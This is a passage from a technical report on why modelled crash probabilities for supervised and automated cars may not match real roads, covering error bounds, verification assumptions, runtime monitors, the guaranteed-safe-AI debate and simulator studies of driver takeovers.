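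| Crashes per million miles driven | Rate | 489 is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in police-reported crashes, US, 2024 | 3.3 | 150 |
| Drivers in all crashes, with unreported ones, US, 2024 | 7.1 | 70 |
| Ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, any crash | 65 | 7.5 |

The second row is NSC's estimate of 23.3 million drivers in crashes divided by the national mileage. The third is from a study described in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which put the rate at one crash per 15,414 miles of dense city driving. Under-reporting therefore can't explain the gap. The assistance system doesn't close it either, since its crash probability of 0.242 still implies 242 crashes per million miles.

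The figure of once in 1,000 miles is only a supposition, and the scenario may be rarer. But for 0.489 to be right, the scenario could come up no more than once in about 69,000 miles, or nearly six years of driving at 12,000 miles a year, even if drivers never crashed in any other way. More likely, 0.489 is much too high for real drivers, who can avoid this crash by braking gently.

The frequency also has to be counted from the point where the modelled scenario begins. Many drivers approach a car that is 10 m/s slower, but most slow down or change lanes before the gap shrinks to 50 metres. Those who don't may be unusually inattentive. A researcher who counts every approach from 150 metres and multiplies by a crash probability that applies at 50 metres will overstate the number of crashes, even if both figures are correct.

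### Whether a halving can survive

A model might correctly estimate the proportion of crashes that a system prevents even if it gets the number of crashes wrong. Eiras and colleagues' system cuts the crash probability to 0.495 times its original value, and for a single scenario that ratio doesn't depend on λ.

In the lorry example, alerts cut the crash probability by 60% whether the driver starts out attentive or distracted, even though a crash is ten times as likely after a distracted start. A researcher can therefore calculate the share of crashes that alerts prevent in this model without knowing how many drivers start out distracted, but would need that number to estimate how many will crash. The reduction also depends on how drivers respond to alerts, and would be zero if real drivers ignored them.

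For all driving, write λ′ and *p*′ for the values with the system, and *w<sub>i</sub>* for the share of today's crashes that happen in scenario *i*. The identity then gives

(new crash rate) / (old crash rate) = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* × (λ′<sub>*i*</sub> / λ<sub>*i*</sub>) × (*p*′<sub>*i*</sub> / *p<sub>i</sub>*)

plus a term for any new kind of crash that the system introduces. A halving in the model becomes a halving on the road only under fairly strict conditions.

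The model must be wrong by the same factor with and without the system. This is doubtful when most of the modelled crashes occur only because the model is inaccurate. Suppose that, of the 0.489 crash probability, 0.488 comes from modelled drivers failing to brake when real drivers would, and 0.001 comes from genuine lapses. A system that cut the first part to 0.241 and did nothing about lapses would produce the published result of 0.242 without preventing any real crashes. A system that prevented only the genuine lapses would barely change the modelled figure, lowering it to 0.488.

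The system must also not change how often the scenario occurs. If drivers who trust it get within 50 metres twice as often, the crash rate becomes 2 × 0.495, or 0.99 of what it was. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, warns that frequencies taken from human driving may not hold for automated vehicles, which behave differently. The concern applies to supervised cars too, because the automation chooses the following distance.

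Finally, the reduction must apply across the scenarios in which people crash. If 5% of crashes happen while closing on a slower car, halving those crashes lowers the total by only 2.5%. The total can even rise if other kinds of crashes become more common, as in this invented example.

| Scenario | Occurs once in | Crash probability, without → with system | Crashes per million miles, without → with system |
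|---|---|---|---|
| Closing fast on a slower car | 10,000 miles | 0.01 → 0.005 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Ordinary following | 1 mile | 0.000001 → 0.000002 | 1 → 2 |
| Both | | | 2 → 2.5 |

The system halves the risk in the dramatic scenario, but the crash rate rises by 25%. Eiras and colleagues' 100 uniformly drawn scenarios can't rule this out.

Comparing a model with the accident record is harder still. Werling and colleagues require the system's injury rate, multiplied by a safety factor greater than one, to be below the human rate at each level of severity. In their illustration, humans cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. They exclude crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The human rate comes from accident statistics and the system's rate from a simulation, so no matching error in the human rate offsets an error in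 the simulation. Showing that the system is safer than a human driver therefore requires the simulation to get the system's absolute injury rate right.

### How small errors grow

Absolute numbers are hard to get right because small errors accumulate. Suppose that a model and the real process have the same states, and that from any state, their probabilities for any set of next states differ by at most ε. Run the two side by side, with the random draws arranged so that they make the same move whenever possible. At each step they separate with probability at most ε, so after *T* steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*T*</sup>. Their probabilities of a crash within *T* steps can therefore differ by at most

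1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*T*</sup> ≤ *T* × ε

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the bound on the left and shows that it is tight, meaning that some pairs of models differ by that much.

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that the crash probability over 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of driving at one step per second, is about 10<sup>−7</sup>. For the possible error to be smaller than this target, 1,000 × ε must be below 10<sup>−7</sup>, so ε must be below 10<sup>−10</sup>. Every probability in the driver model would have to be correct to about ten decimal places.

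No study of drivers could achieve this. A standard formula, used in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), gives a number of independent observations that is enough to estimate one probability to within ε, with a chance δ of being wrong:

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 10<sup>−10</sup> and δ = 0.05, the required number of observations is 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup>. If every car in the United States supplied one observation per second of driving, at an average speed of 30 mph, collecting them would take about 470,000 years. Bounding the probability of a rare event takes fewer observations. To show with 95% confidence that a distracted driver's chance of crashing in the next second is below 10<sup>−10</sup>, a researcher needs about 30 billion independent seconds of distracted driving without a crash, which is about 950 years of distracted driving for one entry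 in the table.

The bound is a worst case, and the actual error depends on which probability is wrong. In the lorry example without alerts, moving 0.01 of an attentive driver's probability from *safe* to *distracted* raises the overall crash probability from 1% to 1.11%. Moving the same 0.01 from *safe* to *crash* raises it to 2.1%. The second error has ten times the effect, and it involves the kind of event researchers have the least data about.

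*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that starts from confidence intervals for the parameters, computes an interval for the final answer, and then collects more data, favouring the components that affect the answer most and are easy to test. With no data, the interval runs from 0 to 1. In one example, too few observations leave a success probability between 0.76 and 0.98, so engineers can't tell whether it meets a requirement of 0.92. The method works for software services because engineers can call a service as often as they like, but they can't test a driver's response to a rare emergency that way.

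Even ε = 10<sup>−10</sup> is not enough if the property has no time limit. A model in which a crash is impossible is almost indistinguishable over 1,000 steps from one in which a crash has a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> at every step. But in the second model the car is certain to crash eventually. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) attributes gaps of this kind to treating states that can reach an event as equivalent to states that can't. A guarantee that covers whether a car ever crashes therefore needs a time limit or a finite road.

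A designer can avoid some of this by not letting safety depend on the estimated probabilities. *Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (Schuurmans, Katriniok and colleagues, 2020) models the driver of the car ahead as a Markov chain with probabilities learned from data. The controller plans for the worst probabilities consistent with the data and relies on the physics of braking for its safety margin. More data makes the ride more efficient, but the margin doesn't depend on it. This works because a computer brakes the following car. There is no equivalent physical limit on how late a human supervisor may respond.

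### Multiplying the automation's errors by the driver's

For a supervised car, the simplest use of the identity has one scenario: the automation makes an error that will cause a crash unless the driver steps in. If this happens once in 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99.9% of the errors, the crash rate is

1/10,000 × 0.001 = 1 in 10 million miles

If the driver catches 99%, the car crashes once every million miles. This seemingly small drop in the driver's catch rate makes crashes ten times as frequent.

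Werling and colleagues explain that carmakers usually limit how sharply a Level 2 system can steer or brake, so that the driver can correct its mistakes, and then rely on the driver to do so. They give one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours as an example of acceptable performance, which at 60 mph is one in 60,000 miles. If each uncorrected failure led to a crash, the driver would have to correct 99.4% of failures to keep such crashes down to one in 10 million miles.

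The catch rate will probably change as the automation improves. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that supervising a test car becomes harder as its automation matures, and that a similar analysis could apply to advanced cars sold to the public. This could cancel the benefit of better automation, as some invented numbers show.

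| Automation errs once in | Driver catches | One crash in |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 99.9% | 10 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 99% | 10 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 95% | 2 million miles |
| 1 million miles | 50% | 2 million miles |
| 10 million miles | 0% | 10 million miles |

In the second row the automation is ten times better than in the first, but the driver misses ten times the share of its errors, so the crash rate is the same. In the third row the driver misses fifty times the share, and there are five times as many crashes as in the first row despite the better automation. The car in the last row is as safe without supervision as the first car is with it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real drivers lose attention this quickly, but holding the catch rate at 99.9% while the automation improves means assuming that they don't lose any.

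A second problem arises even if the automation never changes. The multiplication must use the probability that the driver misses an error *given that the automation has just made one*, which can be much higher than the driver's average. For example, low sun might affect 1% of miles and make it harder both for the automation to avoid errors and for the driver to catch them.

| Conditions | Share of miles | Automation errs once in | Driver would miss | Crashes per million miles of all driving |
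|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 19,800 miles | 0.05% | 0.025 |
| Low sun | 1% | 200 miles | 5% | 2.5 |

Averaged over all miles, the automation still errs once in 10,000 miles and the driver would still miss about 0.1% of errors. Multiplying these averages gives one crash in 10 million miles, but adding up the last column gives one in about 400,000. That is 25 times as many crashes, nearly all of them in low sun. In general, the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance accounts for almost all of the crash rate.

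Engineers face the same difficulty with sensors. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 tests, and the car brakes if at least two detect the pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the probability that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Demonstrating this by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so assuming independence reduces the testing by 99%. But if something blinds all three sensors in one encounter out of 1,000, the true probability of failing to brake is about 90 times higher, and there is a 37% chance that 1,000 tests will include no such encounter.

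Engineers can run all three sensors on the same encounters and count how often they fail together. But they can't measure a driver's catch rate separately and combine it with the automation's error rate later, because the driver's attention depends on how the automation has behaved in the previous weeks. A software update can also lower the catch rate, without any change in the driver, if it removes the errors drivers catch easily and leaves the ones they tend to miss.

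## When a proof about a model applies to a deployed car

A crash probability computed on a driver model is an abstract guarantee. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state when it becomes an operational guarantee about the real car:

(*m*, *x* ⊨ *Ĝ*) ∧ (*u* ⊨ *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ *G*)

Here *m* is the model, *x* is the data behind it, *w* is the real system, *e* is the conditions it operates in, and *u* is all four together. ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model and its data satisfy the abstract guarantee *Ĝ*, and the assumptions *A* hold, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee *G*.

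A common assumption is that the system encounters situations in the same proportions in use as in the data used to build the model. For a driver model, this means the car's buyers must respond as the volunteers in the simulator did.

If any assumption is false for the deployed car, the proof is no longer a reason to think the car is safe, though it may still be. Suppose a proof rests on six assumptions, each of which holds in 99% of driving. All six may hold together in as little as 94% of driving, and a bound of one crash in 10 million episodes doesn't apply to the other 6%.

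### What engineers assume

Li and colleagues collected the assumptions and guarantees from 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on the control, verification and monitoring of cyber-physical systems (machines run by software, such as cars and drones). They found 423 assumptions supporting 321 guarantees, and gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, applying 637 in total.

Modelling assumptions, such as that a simplified description is accurate enough, make up 53.8% of the tags. External constraints make up 19.0%, physical assumptions 18.7%, and assumptions about sensing and perception only 8.5%. Perception assumptions are also a smaller share for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, although failing to detect an obstacle is an obvious cause of crashes.

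Human behaviour has its own tag, but Li and colleagues report only that its share is below 6%. The other published shares allow a tighter estimate. External constraints account for 19.0% of tags, including 10.0 points for tools and prior data such as simulators and 7.1 points for the surroundings and other agents. The remaining 1.9 points, or about 12 tags, cover human behaviour and equipment faults combined.

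This is partly because the survey left out research on how humans interact with such machines. Some assumptions about people may also be tagged under the broad category of system abstraction, which the researchers warn could become a catch-all. The count still shows that a carmaker can't expect the general literature on verified control to supply well-tested assumptions about drivers, but it doesn't show that researchers who model drivers fail to state their assumptions.

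Eiras and colleagues' study of a driver with an assistance system is a useful example because its main assumptions are easy to list. The tags in this table are the closest matches from the survey.

| Assumption | Tag | How to test it | Can the car check it while driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car in front keeps a steady speed | Environment and agents | Radar or camera | Only up to the present moment |
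| No other cars are on the 500 metres of road | Environment and agents | Radar or camera | Within sensor range |
| The system knows both cars' positions and speeds exactly | Sensing | Comparison with better instruments on a test track | No |
| The driver's compliance with suggestions never changes | Human behaviour | Records of many suggestions | No |
| The car runs the software that the researchers checked | System abstraction | Comparison of version numbers | Yes |

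Even the assumptions about traffic are only partly testable, because they concern the future. At 25 m/s, the car takes 20 seconds to cover the 500 metres, and the car in front can brake at any point in that time. No real sensor is exact, so a usable proof would have to replace the assumption of exact sensing with a limit on the error.

Compliance is much harder to test. Suppose a driver changes lanes 30% of the time unprompted and has a compliance of 0.1. To estimate that compliance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about 730 suggestions in the same situation, even if the 30% rate were already known. The driver may well have become more or less compliant by the end of the test.

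Checking the software version is easy, but a new version needs a new proof. The version number also doesn't show how people respond to the software. If an update changes only the sound of an alert and not the rule for when it sounds, drivers may still start to ignore the alert.

### Valid proofs about faulty controllers

Assumptions can also do harm by excluding the cases that matter. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) describe two faulty controllers for automated cars that can be proved safe in a model. They checked the proofs with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

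In both examples, a car drives towards a stationary obstacle and must not pass it. In each cycle, the model places the obstacle, a driving program requests an acceleration, and a safety controller either accepts the request or brakes as hard as possible. When a run of the model breaks an assumption, the prover discards the run instead of counting it as a failure.

In one example, a faulty controller checks only that the car won't pass the obstacle during the next cycle, and ignores the distance the car will then need to stop. Even so, the model assumes that the obstacle is always far enough away for the car to stop. This assumption sounds fair because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears just in front of the bumper.

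Suppose the car is standing 1 metre from the obstacle, a cycle lasts 1 second, and the car can brake at 3 m/s². The driving program requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s², and the controller accepts. One second later, the car is moving at 1.8 m/s and is 0.1 metres from the obstacle, but it needs 1.8²/(2 × 3), or 0.54 metres, to stop.

On a real road, the car would hit the obstacle. In the model, the assumption applies again at the start of the next cycle and discards every run in which the obstacle is less than 0.54 metres ahead. The only runs left are those in which the obstacle has jumped forward by at least 0.44 metres, so the prover finds no collision.

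The other example also assumes that the driving program never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance in one cycle. Together with the assumption about the obstacle, this prevents a collision whatever the safety controller does, so the proof, though valid, is not evidence that the controller works.

Selvaraj and colleagues prove conditions that catch both errors. They catch the jumping obstacle by requiring that, in every state the proof treats as safe, the obstacle can stay where it is. An engineer can catch the untested controller by deleting it from the model and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it does not depend on the controller. Checking only that at least one run passes the filters would miss the second error, because many runs pass in that example.

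A corrected controller accepts a request only if the gap to the obstacle is at least

*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*b*)

where *v* is the car's speed, *T* is the length of a cycle, *a* is the highest acceleration the driving program can request, and *b* is the braking the car can rely on. The last term is the stopping distance that the faulty controller ignored. With a highest acceleration of 2 m/s², the car in the example would need a gap of 1.67 metres, so the controller would refuse to let it move.

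Similar mistakes are easy to make when modelling drivers. Suppose a modeller assumes that a driver always has at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. If the model discards every run that breaks this assumption, it discards all the runs in which the car issues the request too late. A car that often does so can then be proved safe.

The deletion test also works for probabilities. In the lorry example from the start of this report, suppose the modeller assumes that attentive drivers never look away. A driver who starts out attentive then has zero probability of crashing, with or without an alert. Recomputing the probability without the alert would give the same result, showing that the calculation does not test the alert.

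### Giving the model room for error

Engineers can weaken an assumption so that it is more likely to hold. They can replace each exact probability with a range and compute the worst result those ranges allow, as Sadigh and colleagues did for drivers. A Markov decision process with such ranges is called an interval Markov decision process.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, tried this on automatic emergency braking in the driving simulator CARLA. They divided the distance to an obstacle into bins and calculated a confidence interval for the probability of detection in each bin. They then widened each interval, because a camera detects an obstacle more easily at the near end of a bin than at the far end. To have 95% confidence in all the intervals at once, they divided the permitted 5% chance of error among the bins.

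The detection data came from 500 simulated approaches at 6 m/s. The researchers then ran 500 more approaches with the braking system active, starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of them, which puts the crash probability between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence. The range computed from the model contained this whole interval for every bin width they tried. A model that treated the measured detection rates as exact never produced a range containing the true probability.

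This is a better test than Sadigh's or Eiras's models received, because it compares a computed probability with crashes counted separately. It is strong evidence that leaving out uncertainty can invalidate a guarantee. But the interval formula treats the 181,000 detection results as independent, although each approach produced about 360 of them and successive camera images look much alike. Both sets of runs also used the same simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle, so the test doesn't show what would happen in different conditions.

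### Testing whether a new environment fits

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address environments that differ from the one used to build the model. They first build an interval model from data in one environment, with a chance α that the intervals miss the true values. A model checker then finds the highest probability of failure, β, that the intervals allow. Finally, they collect data in a new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that it falls within the original model's intervals.

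For this last step, they divide the possible situations into small tiles. In each tile, they start with no preference among the possible error rates and update this belief with the new data, using Bayes' theorem. They then draw many sets of plausible rates from the updated belief and count the share that falls inside the old intervals. The result is a nested guarantee, with one probability inside another:

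P( P(success in the new environment) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − γ

The inner probability, β, limits the chance of failure on a single run when the model fits. The outer probability, γ, is the chance that the model doesn't fit. In that case the guarantee sets no limit on failures, so the overall probability of failure can be as high as β + γ. If β is one in 10 million and γ is 1%, the overall bound is slightly above 1%. A carmaker who wants to promise one in 10 million therefore needs γ to be about that small too, or a backup that works when the model doesn't fit.

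The main experiment used a simulated agent that had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The model had 576 tiles, with 200 position estimates in each. In four sets of trials with unchanged conditions, the agent always succeeded, and the calculated probability that the model fitted was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a large added error, the agent's success rate ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%, and the calculated probability was zero to four decimal places.

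The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the task was easy because Peper and colleagues left out milder changes. They couldn't say conclusively whether those environments lay inside the model. Milder changes are harder to judge, and a car may meet them in the form of slightly worse light or slightly less attentive drivers. The guarantee was also weak where nothing had changed. The agent never failed there, but the guaranteed success rate from the model checker was only 58%, and the nested guarantee was only 45% even with the best of the four fit probabilities.

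The theorem also applies only if the new environment fits the model as a whole, but the researchers report the median over the tiles. They chose the median so that a few tiles with little data would not lower the result. But the median can be high even if almost half the tiles fit poorly, and for a car those could be the tiles with low sun. Requiring every tile to fit is much stricter. If each of 576 independent tiles fits with probability 0.999, all of them fit with probability 0.56.

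In a second experiment, a car had to climb a hill, guided by a neural network that estimated its position from images. The guaranteed success rate was 99.9% for some starting points, but at one of these the car was already near the goal and moving at its top speed. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that their models grow quickly and that checking each tile separately takes a lot of data.

A version for drivers would need tiles that describe people. Three levels of attention, ten distances to a hazard, five speeds, and an alert that is on or off would give 300 tiles. Testing each tile 200 times would require 60,000 staged hazards, or 12,000 volunteers if each can face five before starting to expect them. Even if all 200 drivers in a tile responded, up to 1.8% of drivers could still miss the hazard at 95% confidence, and the model checker would have to use this worst case.

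Researchers would then need new data for each new environment, including after any software update that changes how drivers behave. They can't quickly put a volunteer in the state of someone who has trusted a car for a year, the way they can place a simulated agent in any tile. They would also have to infer each driver's level of attention, so they would assign some responses to the wrong tile.

### Detecting on the road that a proof no longer applies

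Testing before sale can't cover everything, so engineers also use runtime monitors, which check while the car drives whether the assumptions of a proof still hold. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, derive monitors from proofs about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye uses as a basis for its self-driving car. For two cars in the same lane, the rules require a gap of at least

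*v*<sub>1</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>2</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>max</sub>)

The rear car's speed is *v*<sub>1</sub> and the front car's is *v*<sub>2</sub>. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *b*<sub>max</sub>, while the rear car accelerates at *a* for the whole reaction time ρ and then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub>. Strauss and Mitsch prove that cars that follow the rules never collide in the model, and that any shorter gap would allow a collision.

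The monitor checks each decision the software makes. If the gap is long enough, both cars' accelerations must stay within the assumed limits. If the gap is too short, the rear car must brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder, unless it has already stopped. A method called ModelPlex derives these conditions from the model, so the proof covers every step that passes the check. The check is simple arithmetic on measured distances, speeds and accelerations.

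In one simulation, Strauss and Mitsch gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, and braking then would have prevented the collision that followed. But Selvaraj and colleagues point out that in the example with the jumping obstacle, the controller has already made its unsafe choice by the time a monitor can detect the broken assumption.

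A human driver creates the same problem through the reaction time ρ. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with *a* = 2 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> = 5 m/s² and *b*<sub>max</sub> = 8 m/s². The required gap is 77 metres if the rear driver reacts within one second, and 172 metres if the driver takes three. The car can measure the gap at any moment, but the reaction time only after the driver has reacted. If the gap is 77 metres and the driver hasn't braked after one second, the monitor can report that the assumption was false, but by then the driver has used up the safety margin.

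A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can give an earlier warning by detecting, for example, closed eyes or an empty seat. But people can look straight at a lorry without noticing it. A proof that uses the camera would also have to assume that a driver labelled attentive always brakes in time, which the camera can't confirm from the driver's eyes.

Assumptions about probabilities are harder still to monitor, since a single event can't refute them. Suppose that a car's automation misses a hazard once in 10,000 miles, and that the driver's chance of missing it too has risen from 1% to 5%. At 12,000 miles a year, both would miss the same hazard about once every 17 years on average, and that could cause a crash. Pooling data from many cars would reveal a change in the average driver much sooner, but not which drivers had changed.

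An alarm is also useful only if the driver or the car can respond safely. If the broken assumption is about the software, control can pass to the driver or a simpler backup system. If it is about the driver's attention, a Level 3 car can stop itself, but a Level 2 car may have only the inattentive driver to fall back on.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

AI safety researchers disagree about how much guarantees like these can achieve. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI. Before an AI system's proposed outputs took effect, a verifier would check them against a model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. Supporters list autonomous vehicles among the near-term applications, while critics use self-driving cars as a test case to argue that supporters promise too much.

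The critics' most basic objection is that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Supporters accept that a guarantee concerns a model, and Li and colleagues express the same point as a formula in their transfer condition. The objection is correct for driving, but a guarantee may still hold for a real car, because the model's assumptions may be true and some of them can be tested. For example, engineers can measure how hard a car can brake on a dry road.

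Supporters reply that the model needs only to be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. For example, a model might allow any temperature below 50 degrees instead of predicting the exact value. This is a good reply where physics sets the limits. The RSS proof covers every way the front car could brake, up to the hardest braking, so it doesn't need to predict when the car will brake. For more complicated systems, critics doubt that anyone can build a model that is both sound and tight enough to be useful.

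They have a stronger case when they point out that self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash. Formal methods can still help to find design faults. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose route planner, emergency braking and steering limiter were each simple, but together could leave the car stuttering in the middle of an intersection after a sharp turn. These components interacted badly because of an unfortunate choice of parameters, and testing can easily miss that kind of fault. Finding it makes a car safer but doesn't establish a crash rate.

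The guarantee is conditional, so it still makes sense to monitor whether the condition holds. Supporters themselves want to switch to a backup system when observations stop matching the model. Critics also say that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. That goes too far for a conditional guarantee, but the criticism does apply to the word "guarantee" in a car advertisement, since few buyers would realise that the guarantee no longer holds when they stop paying attention.

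Supporters expect AI to greatly reduce the work needed to produce models and proofs, and for proofs this is already happening. Easier proofs would make it practical to repeat the analysis after every software update, but the measurements of drivers would still be missing.

Critics doubt that anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that covers everything a driver might do. This is the strongest objection for a supervised car. Such a model would have to include a driver who never looks up, and a guarantee that holds even for that driver is possible only if the car doesn't need supervision.

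The lorry example shows how much such caution widens the bounds on crash probability. Without alerts, a driver who started out attentive had a 1% chance of crashing. If the modeller keeps the 5% chance of hitting the lorry in each distracted second but assumes nothing about how often a distracted driver looks up, the crash probability could be anywhere from 0.55% to 10%. If the modeller also assumes nothing about how often attentive drivers look away, the upper limit is 100%. These bounds are sound, but they are too wide to show whether the car is safe enough to sell. Narrowing them requires data on how often real drivers look away and how soon they look back.

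## Driver models compared with real drivers

Most measurements of driver response times come from driving simulators, where researchers can stage the same emergency for every volunteer. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), Liang, Calvert and van Lint review 100 articles on takeovers from conditional automation (Level 3). They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel.

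### How long a takeover takes

Average takeover times vary widely between studies, from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in a 2019 meta-analysis that the review cites, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues list 23 causes of the variation, including drowsiness, workload, what the driver was doing beforehand, the type of alert and the urgency of the situation. These causes influence one another, and experiments rarely use the same set-up, so researchers can't just add up their separate effects. In one experiment, young drivers who weren't on the phone took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Young and old drivers didn't differ significantly in that experiment, but in another, where the drivers had been reading, older drivers took 0.7 seconds longer.

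Takeover time also depends on the time budget, which is how long the driver has before the car reaches the hazard. In one study in the review, drivers took 2.07 seconds on average with a budget of 3 seconds, and 3.47 seconds with a budget of 11 seconds. A modeller therefore can't assume that takeover times measured under one budget will stay the same under another.

Takeover times are typically skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over. That is well above a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds, but the drivers in danger are the ones who need more than 7. Their number depends heavily on the shape of the distribution, as this calculation shows. The skewed rows use a lognormal curve, a common choice for response times, and the standard deviations are invented.

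| Shape of the distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Drivers who need more than 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric bell curve | 2.7 s | 1 s | 1 in 117,000 |
| Skewed | 2.7 s | 1 s | 1 in 440 |
| Skewed | 2.7 s | 2 s | 1 in 26 |

The first two rows have the same mean and standard deviation, but the skewed curve has about 270 times as many late drivers. A better alert could also lower the mean without preventing any crashes, if it only sped up drivers who were already quick enough.

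Simple Markov chains get the distribution of response times wrong in a different way. If a distracted driver is equally likely to respond at every moment and takes 2.7 seconds on average, 17% of drivers will respond within half a second, which is barely enough time to look up and move a foot, and 7.5% will take more than 7 seconds. A modeller can correct this by splitting the response into stages, such as looking up, understanding the scene and acting, but then has to measure how long each stage takes.

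### The seconds after the driver takes control

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied the takeover buffer, their term for the time a driver has left to avoid a hazard after touching the brake. They put 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. Each driver took over nine times, always with a crash blocking the lane 7 seconds ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that the drivers did until the takeover request.

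In heavier traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and felt less safe. The memory task had weaker effects and made no significant difference to braking or steering. Drivers performed best and were most satisfied when they had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds.

This last finding may mean that extra time helps drivers, or that people who respond quickly are better at the rest of the manoeuvre. The budget was always 7 seconds, so only drivers who responded within 1 to 2 seconds had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. The researchers would have to vary the budget to tell these explanations apart.

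Drivers generally said they wanted more than 7 seconds to take over. From their answers, Liang and colleagues derived a rule under which the car predicts the driver's takeover time and adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. So a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds in total, while a slower driver with a predicted 3.1 seconds would get only 8.4. The rule's average error in matching drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than that of a flat 7 seconds, but no drivers tried it.

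No one crashed in the experiment. Even if all 513 takeovers were independent, that result would be compatible with a crash probability of up to 0.6% per request. They weren't independent, because the same 57 people made them all. The drivers had also practised for ten minutes, and each request came within a minute of the automation starting, so the experiment didn't test how drivers respond after, for example, an hour of watching a film.

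### Failures without a warning

Drivers using partial automation (Level 2) often get no request to take over, because the car hasn't noticed the hazard. Wang, He and colleagues staged such silent failures for 48 drivers in a moving simulator in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026). Each driver met six failures on a city route, three with a hazard in plain view, such as a construction zone, and three with a hazard hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Half the drivers drove by day and half at night.

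The published totals cover 218 events, although 48 drivers with six events each would make 288. The driver never took over in 32 of them (about 15%). The odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times lower for hidden hazards than for visible ones. The sample is small, so these ratios are imprecise (the night ratio could plausibly be from 6 to 40), but the effects are too large to be due to chance.

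The true share of crashes would probably have been higher than 15%, because the simulator paused as soon as the driver braked or steered, and the researchers counted this as a success. On average, drivers acted only 1.1 seconds before the impact would have happened. At 50 km/h, a car that immediately brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time only if the driver acts at least 0.87 seconds before impact, so some drivers who acted late might still have crashed.

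Three-quarters of the drivers had a display on the windscreen that showed what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both. The type of display made no significant difference to how often drivers took over, although drivers reported greater awareness or trust with some displays.

These drivers missed far more than the 0.1% of errors assumed in the most favourable row of the earlier supervision arithmetic. The figures aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues chose difficult hazards. But the drivers had practised on a silent failure beforehand and met another every few minutes, which should have made them more alert than an owner whose car hasn't failed for months. The result for night driving matters more for the formal models, because darkness can also make hazards harder for a car's cameras to detect. It could therefore link the car's errors to the driver's, as low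 sun did in the earlier example.

A driver who notices the failure may still have to overcome the car's steering. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers overtake slower traffic on a simulated country road while the automation steered. In every automated drive, which lasted under two minutes, the car headed for a motorcyclist it had failed to detect. With one type of control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel throughout. With the other, the automation yielded when the driver pushed, then gradually resumed steering once the driver had relaxed for a second.

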